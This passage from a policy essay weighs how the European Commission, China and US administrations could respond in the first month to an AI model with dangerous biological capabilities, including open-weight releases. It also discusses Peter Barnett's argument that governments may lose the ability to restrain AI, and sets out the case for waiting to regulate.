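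**The European Commission** has the power to recall models, but it could not recall one that nobody in Europe could buy, because the AI Act largely exempts research before a model goes on sale. It could ask the company how it assesses biological risk in the models it already sells in Europe. A company that had signed the Code of Practice would have to send the AI Office a report, but only before releasing the model in Europe. After the break-ins of July 2026, officials took until October to send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions. Judging by that record, the Commission would at most send a letter and call Washington in the first month.

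**The Chinese government** would have almost no legal power over the American company, and it might be slow to react publicly. Its minister of state security commented on Mythos five months after the announcement. If a Chinese company had built the model, officials could refuse to register a public service based on it. The registration rules would not stop the company from using the model internally, but officials also guide companies in private, and few companies would ignore that guidance. The government would probably restrict the model quickly and in secret, so foreigners might notice only a late launch. Approved state institutions would probably still get access to the model.

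In all four cases, the government depends on the developer for its first information. A duty to report such a result within days would therefore help more in the first month than most of the stronger powers under discussion.

### If the model's weights are already public

The answers change if anyone can already download the model, because neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. *The Closing Window* notes that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running a frontier model takes only a few specialised chips, although training one may need 10,000 to 100,000.

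American export controls generally do not apply to software its developer has already published, and the White House's voluntary review excludes open-weight models. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market, and China could close public services that use it. Either step would reduce casual use but would not stop a determined person from using the model.

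Either kind of US administration would then have to focus on the physical stages. In the first month it could warn DNA suppliers, ask them to screen every order and customer, pay for more disease surveillance, and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The police could investigate suspicious purchases. Suppliers would mostly be cooperating voluntarily, and one careless supplier could undo much of the benefit. The stalled Senate bill is a useful precaution now, but after an open release, the failure to pass it would be the most urgent gap in American law.

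### Whether governments can afford to wait

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. Barnett lists 15 ways this could happen. He considers four reversible, such as AI companies' political influence, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of AI chips to places where nobody tracks them. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the discovery of methods that make such a model cheap to train.

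Barnett argues that even a model that stays inside a company causes a lasting problem. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and no known method can prove to another country that a developer has deleted them all. He adds that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a government that waits for a clear signal may already have passed it. He recommends taking inexpensive steps now: tracking AI chips, building ways to verify what they are doing, making companies report dangerous abilities, and talking to China.

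The argument is strongest for open weights, where the loss is plainly permanent. It is less useful for deciding when to act, because if nobody can identify the point of no return, the same reasoning would have justified acting in 2020 and would justify it in 2040. The preparations are also less neutral than they sound, because they would be the foundation for a system that bans large training runs and restricts some research. Barnett's institute wants such a system, but many governments do not. A government could reasonably adopt the reporting duty without the other preparations.

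There is a serious case for waiting to regulate. The only large laboratory trial found no clear effect, and the latest OpenAI model was not distinctly better at biology than earlier ones. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's August report, told Owens that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Restrictions can also hinder medical research, because scientists develop medicines with the same biological data and tools that worry Guerra. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its threat to it. A rule written too early could slow defensive work and, like the flu plans, miss the real danger.

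In a survey of more than 100 national security experts reported by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. The survey reflects experts' judgement rather than a measurement of the risk, but planning for an outbreak also takes years.

The case for waiting applies mainly to measures that would have large downsides if the danger turned out to be small, such as banning a model or closing off scientific data. Guerra herself proposes a compromise that would restrict the riskiest data to legitimate scientists. The case hardly applies to a duty to report test results, or to DNA screening, which is useful even against people who don't use AI.
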